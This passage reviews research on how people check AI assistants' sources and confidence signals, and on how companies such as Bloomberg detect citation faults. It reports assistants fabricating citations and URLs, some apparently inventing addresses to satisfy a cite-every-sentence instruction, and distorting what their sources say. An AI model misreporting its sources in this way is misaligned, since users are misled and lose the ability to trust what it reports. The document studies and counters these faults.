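John and colleagues also surveyed 380 law students about invented cases and checking habits, but did not test whether the students could spot outdated law. Students who had come across several fabricated citations rated their own checking at 4.2 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.8 for students who had come across none. Experience of false citations may make people more careful, or careful people may find more of them. Self-reports may also exaggerate how much people check. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research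 Agents* describes a survey of researchers in which 87% said they always verified citations from AI systems, yet 42% copied reference entries without checking them.

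## Experiments on displaying sources and uncertainty

Few people open an assistant's sources, so what they can see without clicking matters a lot. Researchers have tried placing sources closer to the text, colouring doubtful passages, adding confidence levels and hedging the wording. Most measured clicks, ratings or agreement, and fewer checked whether people got more answers right.

### Where the sources appear

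In *Seeing to Think?*, He and Liu (2026) had 372 people write a short essay on a policy question, such as whether the US government should provide universal health care. Participants used a chatbot that searched the web, and had to send it at least four messages and cite at least four sources. Everyone could see each source's title, web domain and a snippet of its text, but the layout varied. The table gives averages per person.

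| Layout | Where the details appeared | Times the mouse passed over a source card | Times people opened a source | Seconds spent reading sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsible list | Behind a button above the answer | 5.5 | 4.5 | 69 |
| Hover cards | On a card, when the mouse was over a citation | 6.2 | 1.2 | 23 |
| Footer | Below each answer | 26.0 | 2.2 | 41 |
| Sidebar | Beside the sentence with the citation | 33.1 | 2.6 | 52 |

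The chatbot gave about 26 citations per conversation, so people opened few of them in any layout. The mouse counts exaggerate the differences between layouts, because footer and sidebar cards were always on the screen and the mouse could cross them by accident. People could also read those cards without using the mouse. The collapsible list probably led people to open more sources because they had to click to see much about a source.

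Hover cards interrupted the work least. After adding a citation, people with hover cards went straight back to writing 39% of the time, and this sequence was among the six most common only in that layout. They also opened the fewest sources, perhaps because the card already gave them enough information. In a company, this could be good or bad, depending on what the card shows. A card reading "Employee handbook: unused leave of up to 10 days carries over" would reassure an employee who had the wrong limit, but adding "HR replaced this in January 2025" would correct the mistake.

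A language model scored the essays on skills such as combining sources and weighing evidence. Compared with the collapsible list, the sidebar changed the overall score by about

−0.36 + 0.02 × (number of citations)

The sidebar therefore did worse with few citations and better with more than about 18, although rounding in the published figures means the crossover could be anywhere from 14 to 24. He and Liu suggest that the sidebar works as an external memory when there are many sources to track. The evidence is modest, because they didn't control how many citations each person saw and they tested many combinations of layout and skill. An answer about leave with three sources is well within the range where the sidebar did worse.

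Layout made no significant difference to trust or to how transparent the chatbot seemed. A company can probably make sources more visible without putting users off, but it shouldn't expect the layout alone to make them more doubtful of a bad answer.

### Colour-coded quotations

*Glanceable Verification Indicators for AI-Assisted Storytelling* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested colours that showed how closely a quotation matched its source. Twenty-six journalists, film-makers and other creative professionals developed story ideas about climate change, using an assistant that quoted from 162 research documents. Each person spent 20 minutes with plain quotations and 20 minutes with underlined ones. A green underline meant a strong match, yellow a partial match and red a weak one. Clicking an underlined quotation opened the source at that passage. Both versions also had numbered badges,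 and hovering over one showed the file name, organisation, document type and year.

On average, people moved the mouse over citations 3.5 times in the plain version and 21.4 times in the coloured one. Much of this increase comes from the design, because only badges responded to the mouse in the plain version, so hovers over quotations weren't counted. In the coloured version, 525 of the 555 hovers were on underlines and 30 were on badges, compared with about 90 on badges in the plain version. The colours seem to have drawn people away from the badges, which gave the document's year.

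The colours directed attention to doubtful quotations. People who used both underlines and badges hovered over each low-confidence underline about 3.2 times and each high-confidence one about 0.9 times. The warnings were also mostly right. The researchers reviewed all 84 yellow and red quotations and judged 79 wrong, nearly all because the assistant had invented them or attributed them to the wrong source. They didn't review the other 1,256 quotations, so the number of errors marked green is unknown.

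In Xu and colleagues' experiment, people opened sources 2.6 times with coloured underlines and 1.8 times without, a difference that could be chance. Only the number of visits shorter than 30 seconds rose significantly. With the colours, trust rose from 4.6 to 5.1 out of 7. Li and Aral's orange highlighting had lowered trust, and the results may differ because more than nine in ten of Xu and colleagues' underlines were green. The experiment didn't measure whether participants caught more errors, so it isn't clear that the extra trust was justified.

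A word-for-word quotation of "10 days" from the 2022 handbook would get a green underline. One participant complained about outdated sources, which the colours could not show.

### What people take "confidence" to mean

A confidence level could avoid this problem by reflecting doubts about the document as well as the quotation, though readers may not know which doubts it covers. *When Should I Trust This?*, by Warren and colleagues, combines interviews, a survey and an experiment on this question. The eight people interviewed were 16 to 29 years old and saw mock-ups of a chatbot with labels such as "high confidence" or "85%". They understood "confidence" in several ways, so the same label on the leave answer could mean quite different things.

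| Meaning given to "85% confident" | What it would claim about "10 days" |
|---|---|
| Chance that the answer is right | The limit is probably 10 days |
| Share of the answer that is accurate | Most of what the assistant wrote is true |
| Faithfulness to the source | The answer closely matches the handbook |
| Agreement among sources | Most of the documents found give 10 days |
| The assistant has already checked | The employee doesn't need to |

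If the search returned four copies of the handbook, the claims about faithfulness and agreement would be true even though the answer was wrong. Several people switched between meanings during a single interview. NATO's Admiralty code at least rates the source and the information separately, so readers don't have to guess which one a rating refers to, as they do with a single percentage.

The survey covered 1,000 American adults who used AI chatbots at least monthly. Of these, 947 said they checked some answers but not all, 39 said they never checked and 14 said they always did. Those who checked mostly looked for more information online or read the sources the chatbot gave. Asking the chatbot how confident it was was among the least common methods. Yet 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot was unsure about health advice, and 59% said the same about everyday matters. People may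 want to be told when a chatbot is unsure without having to ask, though they may also overstate how often they check.

In the experiment, 5,151 people each saw a screenshot of one chatbot answer. The answer was about houseplant care, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug, and it was either right or wrong. Some people saw no signal, while others saw a confidence label, a more prominent confidence bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%), source icons, or source icons with a sentence expressing high or low confidence. High and low confidence each appeared with both right and wrong answers.

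Participants rated correct answers 3.78 out of 5 for accuracy and incorrect ones 3.63. Answers shown with high confidence averaged 3.77, and those shown with low confidence averaged 3.62. Ratings therefore differed by only about 0.15 points, whether the comparison was by correctness or by displayed confidence. Even answers shown with low confidence were rated above the midpoint of the scale on average.

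Once the researchers told participants whether the answer was right, the type of signal no longer made a significant difference to trust. Trust rose by about 0.45 points among people who learned that the answer was right and fell by 1.42 among those who learned that it was wrong. The small effects measured before this feedback are more relevant, because an employee usually books a holiday before finding out whether the assistant was right. Those effects may understate what signals can do, because participants had no decision to make and were looking at a screenshot, so they couldn't open the sources.

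Warren and colleagues suggest erring towards low confidence, because trust fell sharply after a confident wrong answer but not after a correct low-confidence one. That comparison mixes the effect of confidence with the effect of being wrong. Averaged over right and wrong answers, trust fell by 0.57 points after high confidence and 0.41 after low confidence. Some of that gap may be because trust in confident answers started higher.

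### Numbers against words

Most interviewees preferred percentages to "high" and "low" because percentages seemed more exact. In the experiment, however, participants trusted percentages least, significantly less than confidence labels or source icons. The gaps were only about 0.13 to 0.16 standard deviations, and lower trust isn't a fault when an answer is doubtful. The formats didn't differ significantly in how far accuracy ratings moved between high and low confidence, which is the more useful comparison.

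*Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) trained models to express doubt in words or in numbers, and the models learned both about equally well. A developer can therefore choose whichever format readers understand better.

An answer's opening words can strongly affect whether people rely on it. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on 4% of answers beginning "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% of those beginning "I'm pretty sure it's" and 92% of those beginning "I'm completely sure it's". The published rates are multiples of 4%, which suggests only about 25 judgements per phrase, so small differences mean little. Nearly all the weakest phrases contained "maybe", so the experiment can't separate the effect of "maybe" from that of "not sure". Still, if an assistant said "I'm not sure, maybe it's 5 days", many employees would probably reject that limit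 even if it was correct.

*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) summarises research which found that negative wording makes people's numerical interpretations less precise. The research also found that different groups of people broadly agree on what most probability words mean, but not on "possible". "The limit is likely to be 5 days" should therefore be clearer than "It is possible that the limit is 5 days".

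*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) compared personal and impersonal expressions of doubt. The researchers asked 404 people to answer eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants had help from a fictional AI search engine that was right half the time. Some saw a personal hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", at the start of half its answers, while others saw an impersonal one, such as "There is uncertainty, but it seems". The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than an unhedged one.

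Compared with no hedges, personal hedges made people agree with the system less often and answer correctly more often. In an exploratory analysis, the improvement came from people accepting fewer wrong answers. The hedges didn't indicate which answers were wrong, so people must have identified the wrong ones some other way, such as through their own reasoning or an outside source. Impersonal hedges had similar but weaker effects that could be due to chance. This doesn't show that personal wording works better, because the difference between the two effects may be small.

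Neither wording gave a reason for the doubt, so an employee couldn't tell whether the doubt was about the assistant's reading of the handbook or the handbook itself. "There is a 70% chance that 5 days is the current limit" would at least clarify what the number refers to.

### A general warning against a specific reason

Many chatbots display a standing reminder that they can make mistakes. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025) tested such a reminder in an experiment with 400 people. Each person answered two logic questions from the US law school admission test (LSAT) and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They answered alone first, then saw advice from GPT-4o and could change their answers. For some participants, every piece of advice ended with a reminder to verify the information because the model might not know the full context.

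The reminder significantly improved the balance between following good advice and following bad advice on the logic questions, but not on the bean jars. This improvement is surprising because the reminder was attached to all the advice, so it couldn't show which advice was wrong. It may have prompted people to reconsider answers they had already worked out themselves, but most employees won't have worked out a leave limit before asking. Participants also saw the reminder only four times, and Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore a warning that never changes.

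Unlike a general reminder, a specific reason can distinguish some answers from others. The rates in this table are invented, and 10% of all answers are wrong, as in the earlier calculation.

| Label | Appears on wrong answers | Appears on right answers | Chance of error with the label | Chance of error without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "AI can make mistakes" | 100% | 100% | 10% | – |
| "This page was last reviewed in 2022" | 60% | 40% | 14% | 7% |
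| "HR replaced this page in January 2025" | 30% | 1% | 77% | 7% |

The review date is more useful than the general reminder, but it is a weak clue here. An employee who rejected every answer from a page with an old review date would reject six right answers for each wrong one. The replacement notice appears on fewer of the wrong answers, but an answer that carries it is usually wrong, and the notice also shows the employee where to look next.

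None of these experiments directly compared a general warning with a specific reason. The closest evidence comes from Warren and colleagues' experiment, which tested source icons with worded confidence. One low-confidence version said that few sources gave the same gardening instructions and suggested checking another source. People who saw icons with worded confidence, whether high or low, gave the chatbot the highest ratings for providing enough information to judge accuracy, at 3.50 out of 5, compared with 3.34 for the confidence bubble. This suggests that people appreciate a reason, but not that a reason helps them reject wrong answers.

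### Fewer errors accepted against more right answers rejected

A display that makes people doubt everything will reduce how many wrong answers they accept, so researchers also need to count the right answers people reject. Bo and colleagues counted both for the reminder and two other displays. One highlighted words the model had been less likely to choose. The other gave the reasoning but left out the answer, so people had to work it out themselves.

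Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, reported similar figures for 192 people answering eight hard medical questions. Participants could open links or search the web. The displays showed the model's uncertainty about the whole answer, each step in its reasoning, or each word. Every group read the same AI answers, half of which were right.

| Experiment | Display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
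|---|---|---|---|
| Bo and colleagues, logic questions | Plain advice | 66% | 56% |
| | General reminder | 71% | 44% |
| | Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% |
| | Reasoning without the answer | 58% | 37% |
| Villavicencio and colleagues | No uncertainty shown | 83% | 52% |
| | One score for the whole answer | 77% | 55% |
| | A score for each step | 82% | 52% |
| | Shading for each word | 89% | 57% |

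The two halves of the table aren't directly comparable, because Bo and colleagues counted only cases where the advice differed from the person's first answer. Many of the differences within each half could also be due to chance. Leaving out the answer and highlighting both significantly reduced how often people accepted wrong advice on the logic questions. Both also seemed to reduce how often people accepted right advice, though not significantly.

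Suppose an assistant is right in 90 of 100 cases where it contradicts what an employee had assumed. If highlighting worked as it did on the logic questions, employees would reject about 13 more right answers and accept about 2 fewer wrong ones. Employees who fell back on their own assumptions would be much worse off. But if everyone who rejected an answer spent 5 minutes asking HR, and each accepted error wasted 60 minutes, highlighting would save about 36 minutes over the 100 cases. It would lose time overall if an accepted error wasted less than 40 minutes. Highlighting could therefore be useful where HR replies quickly, but harmful where employees have nobody to ask.

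People who doubt advice can still judge it poorly. On the logic questions, people's confidence in their own answers rose more when they were wrong to follow or ignore the advice than when they were right to. The general reminder was the only display with which following bad advice raised confidence significantly less than following good advice did.

Marking individual words gave conflicting results. It made people more cautious in Bo and colleagues' experiment, but in Villavicencio and colleagues' medical experiment it significantly raised overall agreement with the AI, from 67% to 73%. People in the medical experiment may have known less about the subject, and they may have taken unmarked words as confirmed. Both experiments calculated uncertainty from the probability the model gave each word. This is a poor guide for company records, because a model copying "10 days" from the handbook would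 give "10" a high probability, leaving it unmarked even if the handbook was wrong.

People who saw an uncertainty score for each reasoning step clicked fewer links and made fewer web searches than people who saw no uncertainty, and they reported relying more on the AI. The size of the drop in clicks is uncertain because the paper's figures conflict. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the display was clear enough for people to judge reliability without outside help, but people who saw it didn't get significantly more final answers right. The share of right answers was between 62% and 66% in all four groups, with no significant differences. The researchers suspect that the scores were partly at fault, because models often underestimate their own uncertainty.

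### Labels for dates, versions and approval

None of these experiments varied a source's date, version or approval status. Xu and colleagues' badges included the year, but the researchers varied the underlines and kept the badges the same. Łajewska and Balog's notes described missing sources and missing parts of a topic, not expired documents. It is therefore unknown whether employees would notice labels such as "2022", "last reviewed in 2022" or "replaced in January 2025", or which they would respond to best.

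Tests on language models suggest some caution about how to word such labels. *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA* (2026) gave models two conflicting versions of a text and changed only a separate collection-date field, keeping each version's text and timestamp the same. The field influenced the answers, but not always in line with the role the prompt gave it. Company files have several such dates, for when a page was created, edited, reviewed or indexed, and an employee could confuse them in a similar way.

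A company whose files don't record which pages HR has replaced might ask a model to identify them. Ahmed and colleagues tested this approach with current and outdated versions of 87 medical recommendations. They gave two models the date of each document and the date of the question, and asked whether the recommendation was current, superseded or uncertain. Llama labelled every outdated version "superseded", but also 39 of the 87 current ones. If one in ten pages in a company's index were outdated and Llama had the same error rates, only about a fifth of the pages it labelled "superseded" would be outdated.

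## Company assistants, click records and surveys of users

Experiments show how people react to faults that researchers planted. Records from assistants in daily use show which faults arise on their own and how often people check, though the records rarely include the right answers.

### Invented links and misplaced citations at Bloomberg

*EvidenT* provides one of the most detailed records, from a pilot with 55 employees at the financial data company Bloomberg. They ran into three recurring faults. Some answers gave plausible web addresses for pages the search had not returned. Others cited a real document that didn't contain the statement, which the paper calls citation drift. Sometimes the citation was right, but the supporting text was hard to find in a long document.

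The prompt included instructions to answer only from the supplied documents and to cite their addresses, so instructions alone didn't prevent these faults. The model could invent addresses because it typed them itself. Having the model cite passage labels, which software then turns into links, would prevent this because the software can reject any label that matches no passage. Citation drift would remain, because the model could still attach a valid label to the wrong sentence.

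Bloomberg's repair adds a check between the search and the final answer:

1. The system sends the question to the search tools of several internal collections and pools the documents they return.
2. A language model copies out relevant passages word for word and gives the address of the document each came from.
3. Software splits each passage into overlapping five-word sequences and looks for them in that document.
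4. Depending on the result, the software keeps, trims, relinks or drops the passage.
5. The language model writes an answer from the remaining passages, with a citation after each sentence.

The score in the third step is

overlap = (five-word sequences found in the document) / (all five-word sequences in the passage)

| Overlap | What the software does |
|---|---|
| Above 0.7 | Keeps the passage and its link |
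| Above 0 and up to 0.7 | Keeps only the matching text |
| 0 | Looks for another retrieved document with an overlap above 0.7 and corrects the link, or drops the passage if there is none |

For example, "Employees may carry over up to 10 days of unused annual leave" has 12 words and eight five-word sequences. If the model miscopied "10" as "15", five of the sequences would no longer match, and the overlap would fall to 3/8, or about 0.38. The software would then keep only the matching text, which doesn't include the number.

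The check is weaker for longer passages. One wrong word breaks at most five sequences, so a passage of 21 words or more would still score above 0.7 and pass with the wrong number in it. Similarly, if the model copied a long paragraph from the HR policy but linked it to a draft that differed only in the number, the software would keep the wrong link.

Bloomberg chose the threshold of 0.7 after trying several settings. With the larger of two models, this threshold kept 91% of passages and left 0.6% partly unsupported. A threshold of 0.9 lowered the unsupported share to 0.2% but kept only 81% of passages. These figures count a passage as unsupported only if its overlap is below the threshold, so they would miss a single wrong number in a long paragraph.

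The researchers then compared the repaired system with two prompts on about 500 questions from the pilot, using Llama 3.1 8B and the larger Llama 3.3 70B.

| Method | Answers citing an expert-chosen document, smaller and larger model | Answers with an invented citation, smaller and larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt for citations | 52%, 73% | 31%, 18% |
| Prompt for a citation after every sentence | 47%, 71% | 54%, 23% |
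| EvidenT | 77%, 93% | 0%, 0% |

Requiring a citation for every sentence backfired, especially with the smaller model, which may have made up addresses to meet the requirement. The check also corrected many links, as the larger model had attached the wrong address to 13.5% of copied passages and the smaller one to 24.2%.

Checking whether an answer cites an expert-chosen document is a lenient test, because one citation on the experts' list is enough to pass even if the others are wrong. The researchers didn't report how many answers were correct. They tried using a language model to judge whether passages were relevant, but its ratings correlated only weakly with those of human experts (0.3). They blame the specialised subject matter, and other companies that use automatic graders may have specialised material too.

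The repaired system stays very close to the wording of its sources. About 98% of the ten-word sequences in the larger model's answers appeared in the cited documents, up from 32% with the ordinary prompt. This suits questions about the exact wording of a rule. The system may be less useful when records conflict, because an answer such as "HR's page gives 5 days, though an older handbook gives 10" has to combine two documents, and the researchers did not design the system to combine or paraphrase sources.

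None of the steps checks whether a document is correct or in force, so an exact quotation from the 2022 handbook would still have an overlap of 1. When users click a citation in Bloomberg's interface, it takes them to the supporting text and highlights it. This makes a misquotation easier to catch but could make an outdated rule more convincing. The experts' list of documents that support a correct answer would help in a test, but no such list exists for new questions.

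Bloomberg later ran the system for five months with more than 200 employees. The rate of positive ratings was 28% higher than for an ordinary RAG system, ratings of relevance rose by 19%, and 90% of users kept using it. The check added about 2 seconds to a wait of about 10 seconds. The researchers warn that the search, the interface, the mix of users and their working habits could have affected these results. The 28% is a relative increase, so it could mean a rise from 50% to 64% or from 70% to 90%. Employees were also rating answers to questions they had asked because they didn't know the answer, so they may not have noticed errors.

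### How often people open the sources

Bloomberg reported ratings but not how often employees opened the highlighted passages. The best large-scale evidence on clicks comes from web search. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) analysed the March 2025 browsing of 900 US adults who had agreed to let the researchers monitor their devices. Google showed an AI-written summary on about 18% of their searches.

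| What people did next | Pages with an AI summary | Pages without one |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked a source cited in the summary | 1% | – |
| Clicked an ordinary search result | 8% | 15% |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

The 1% figure is probably somewhat too low. The researchers counted only the first three sources in each summary, although users could open a longer list. They also collected the search pages on April 10 and 11, when Google may already have changed the summary or its sources. Some people who clicked an ordinary result may also have been checking the summary.

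People were less likely to click a result when a summary was present, even after the researchers adjusted for the length and form of the query and each person's habits. This doesn't prove that the summaries caused the difference, because Google may show them for questions that need less reading. The "ended the session" measure is also loose, since it includes anyone who left the browser for five seconds.

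Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, measured how often students hovered over and clicked references in assistants' answers. Twelve undergraduates asked nine assistants questions such as why leaves change colour in autumn, and judged the accuracy of the answers. The instructions didn't mention references. Both rates were highest for ChatGPT, where students hovered over references about 22% of the time and clicked them about 12% of the time.

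Twelve students are too few for precise rates, and the assistants were the versions available in July 2025. The result is still notable because the students were asked to judge accuracy, which should have encouraged them to check. Participants in Ding and colleagues' experiment, who were not asked to do this, checked about one cited answer in ten. These rates are consistent with Warren and colleagues' survey, in which nearly everyone claimed to check some answers, because even a person who checks one answer in a hundred could truthfully claim that.

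Employees may check answers to company questions more often, since a mistake about their leave matters more than a mistake about general knowledge. But if 1,000 employees received the answer "10 days" with a link to the handbook, 10 would open the link at the rate for Google's summaries, and 120 would at the students' rate for ChatGPT.

Ouyang and Narechania also scored 1,517 references from 1 to 4 on qualities such as authority and currency (how up to date they were). Hunyuan-TurboS, an assistant from the Chinese company Tencent, ranked third of nine for authority, at 3.02, but last for currency, at 1.76, a difference that a single "quality" score would hide. The number of references can also be uninformative, since Claude gave exactly ten in every repeated trial, whatever the question.

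### Real sources that still mislead

People who do open a source may find that it doesn't say what the answer claims, or that it is the wrong kind of source for the subject. Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Misguidance*, measured both problems in assistants that search the web. In March and April 2026, they asked ten models from five companies 11,200 questions from 28 online expert communities. They retrieved the cited pages and had a language model, GPT-4o-mini, assess 761,495 citations.

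The fidelity assessment compared each sentence with the page it cited. The suitability assessment depended on both the subject and the type of source, so a forum could be a good source on programming but a poor one on medicine.

| Model | Citations that distorted the source | Citations to an unsuitable source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 42.3% | 8.0% |
| Claude Haiku | 12.3% | 30.1% |
| All ten models | 30.6% | 27.1% |

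GPT-5 tended to choose suitable sources but misreport them, while Claude Haiku reported its sources more faithfully but often chose blogs. No model did well at both choosing sources and reporting them. In most of the distorted citations, the claim did not appear on the cited page at all. These cases made up 24.5% of all citations.

Distortion and unsuitable sources mostly occurred in different citations. About 69% of citations passed the fidelity test, but at least 28% of those pointed to unsuitable sources. A check like Bloomberg's would therefore approve many citations to unsuitable sources, even if it caught every distortion.

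A better model may do little to improve the choice of sources. Claude Sonnet differed from the smaller Claude Haiku by less than 2 percentage points on both measures. Perplexity's reasoning model distorted 18.0% of its citations, compared with 34.1% for its ordinary model, but their rates of unsuitable sources differed by less than 2 points. Seo and colleagues conclude that source selection depends mainly on each company's search system. This is plausible, but the companies also train their models differently, and comparing ten models can't separate the two explanations. Their conclusion suggests that spending on a company assistant's index and ranking rules may improve source reliability more than spending on a larger model.

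Readers can't detect these differences from the answers. When asked about vitamin A in fish oil, all ten models reached the same conclusion, but Anthropic's models cited the US National Institutes of Health, while Google's and Perplexity's cited marketing blogs. Depending on the model, 71% to 96% of responses contained at least one citation that failed a test of fidelity, suitability or purpose. A response with a dozen good citations and one bad one would count as a failure, so these percentages are weak evidence of how many answers were wrong.

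These rates don't apply directly to company records. The researchers could assess only about 60% of the citations, partly because many sites blocked their software. GPT-4o-mini's judgements agreed well with human raters' on samples of 200, but it is an old, small model. Most importantly, the suitability score depends on the subject and the type of source, not on whether a newer version exists. An outdated government page would score as well as a current one, and a superseded company handbook would presumably count as official.

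### What employees ask for

Click records show what people skip, but not what they would find useful. For their master's thesis, *Bridging Trust and Design of a Multi-Agent LLM-Based HR Chatbot*, Axetorn and Edholm (2025) interviewed six employees of a multinational company. They then built a prototype that answered questions from HR documents and showed it to five of the six.

| What interviewees asked for after the demonstration | Number, out of 5 |
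|---|---|
| A clear statement of the chatbot's limits | 5 |
| Advice on what to do next when it can't answer, such as whom to contact | 5 |
| A link to the source | 3 |
| A notice with details such as the source and the date of its last update | 2 |

All five approved of the chatbot declining to answer when the handbook lacked the information. They wanted it to say that the rule wasn't in the handbook, instead of implying that it had failed to find the rule. But an assistant that searches for passages may have missed the right one, so "I found no rule on this" is safer wording unless the model has read the whole handbook. That is feasible if the handbook fits in a prompt.

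One interviewee described a problem that better search wouldn't fix. The handbook allowed time off when a "close family member" was ill, and HR might extend this to an aunt whom an employee regarded as a parent, but a chatbot that followed the text would probably refuse the request. The chat message in the leave example could reflect a similar exception, which is a good reason to give employees an HR contact even when the written rule is clear.

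People don't always ask for what helps them judge an answer. Four of the five interviewees preferred longer answers, partly because a longer answer might save them a follow-up question. In Steyvers and colleagues' experiments, longer answers raised people's trust without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. The interviewees also saw the correct answer beside the chatbot's, so the demonstration couldn't show whether they would notice an outdated source.

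The prototype named its source in the sentence itself. When asked about holidays, it replied that, according to a section of the "Vacation" document, employees get at least 25 paid days a year. Axetorn and Edholm's automatic grader gave this answer only half marks for relevance because it mentioned the document and section. A developer who tuned an assistant to score well with such a grader could end up removing the source information that employees want.

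In *Un-trusting the Chat*, von Reeken, Salous and Abdenebaoui (2025) asked experts in AI and in how people use computers to design an interface for workplace assistants. The experts proposed colour-coded references, relevance indicators without numbers, and wording that changes with the assistant's uncertainty. These proposals need testing and don't show what works. A relevance indicator could favour the handbook, as similarity search can.

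A company might instead require employees to confirm that they have checked an answer. Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026), in *Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, built a literature-review system that pauses at several points until a person approves its work. After a short trial, 22 of 63 participants (35%) said they would trust its summaries and reports without further checking. This measures stated intentions rather than behavior, but it suggests that some people would approve an answer without reading the source.

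### Labels that say who has checked a page

An assistant can show that a page is current only if someone keeps track of which pages are current. OpenAI's and Microsoft's developer tools leave this to the company using them, which has to keep its approval attributes or its folder of approved policies up to date.

Guru, which sells software for managing company knowledge, makes this upkeep part of its product. Ball (2026), in *This Week in AI Docs*, describes four controls, which she calls owner, clock, scope and gate, and a "verifier", the named person or group responsible for confirming content. Guru paid for this issue of her newsletter. Ball relied on a walkthrough with Guru's staff and its public product pages and did not test the software, so her account is evidence only of what the product is meant to do.

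For the leave policy, the owner would be someone in HR, and a "verified" mark could expire automatically unless that person renewed it by a set date. Suppose HR replaces a page at a random time between reviews and nobody withdraws the old page's mark. The outdated page would keep its mark for six months on average with yearly reviews, and for about six weeks with quarterly reviews.

Frequent reviews take a lot of staff time. Sun and colleagues' imaginary company had 5,000 wiki and reference pages. If each review took 5 minutes, checking every page once a year would take about 417 hours, and checking quarterly would take about 1,667 hours, or roughly one full-time job. It would take less time to withdraw the old page's mark when HR approves its replacement, and to use scheduled reviews to catch marks that people forget to withdraw.

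A verification mark applies to the page, not to the assistant's answer. An assistant could misread a verified HR page and give part-time staff the limit for full-time staff. The mark should therefore appear beside the source's name, with the reviewer and the date.

### An outdated wiki page at Amazon

Companies have little reason to publicise mistakes caused by their own records, but in March 2026 Amazon said that one of its engineers had followed "inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki". Amazon was disputing press reports about faults on its shopping site.

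The size of the harm is unclear. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites a *Financial Times* report of four severe incidents in one week. One lasted six hours and kept shoppers from checking out, opening their accounts or seeing prices. Neither the article nor Amazon's statement identifies which incident involved the wiki, so the six-hour failure may have had another cause.

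The role of AI is also in dispute. In the same statement, Amazon says the cause of the incident was "unrelated to AI" and blames a user error that its systems allowed to spread too far. It adds that no other incident involved AI tools and none involved code written by AI. But Fortune (2026), citing CNBC and the *Financial Times*, reports that an internal document originally listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a "trend of incidents". Someone deleted the reference before the staff meeting about the incidents.

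Amazon had an interest in playing down AI's role, so its admission about the wiki is more credible than its claim that the cause had nothing to do with AI. The explanations are compatible in any case. An outdated page led to bad advice, an engineer acted on it, and weak safeguards let the error spread.

Amazon doesn't say whether the tool named the wiki page or showed its date, or whether the engineer opened the page. The word "inferred" suggests the page may not have stated the advice outright. If so, a groundedness check might have caught the problem. If the page did state the advice, the engineer would have needed to know the page was out of date.

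The value of checking also depends heavily on the task. If a missed error wasted 100 hours of staff time instead of 60 minutes, a 5-minute check would be worth making when the chance of error was above about 0.08%, rather than about 8%. An engineer should then check even an assistant that is wrong once in a thousand answers, using a source other than the same wiki page. Amazon says it has fixed the problem and updated its internal guidance, but does not say whether its tools now flag outdated pages.
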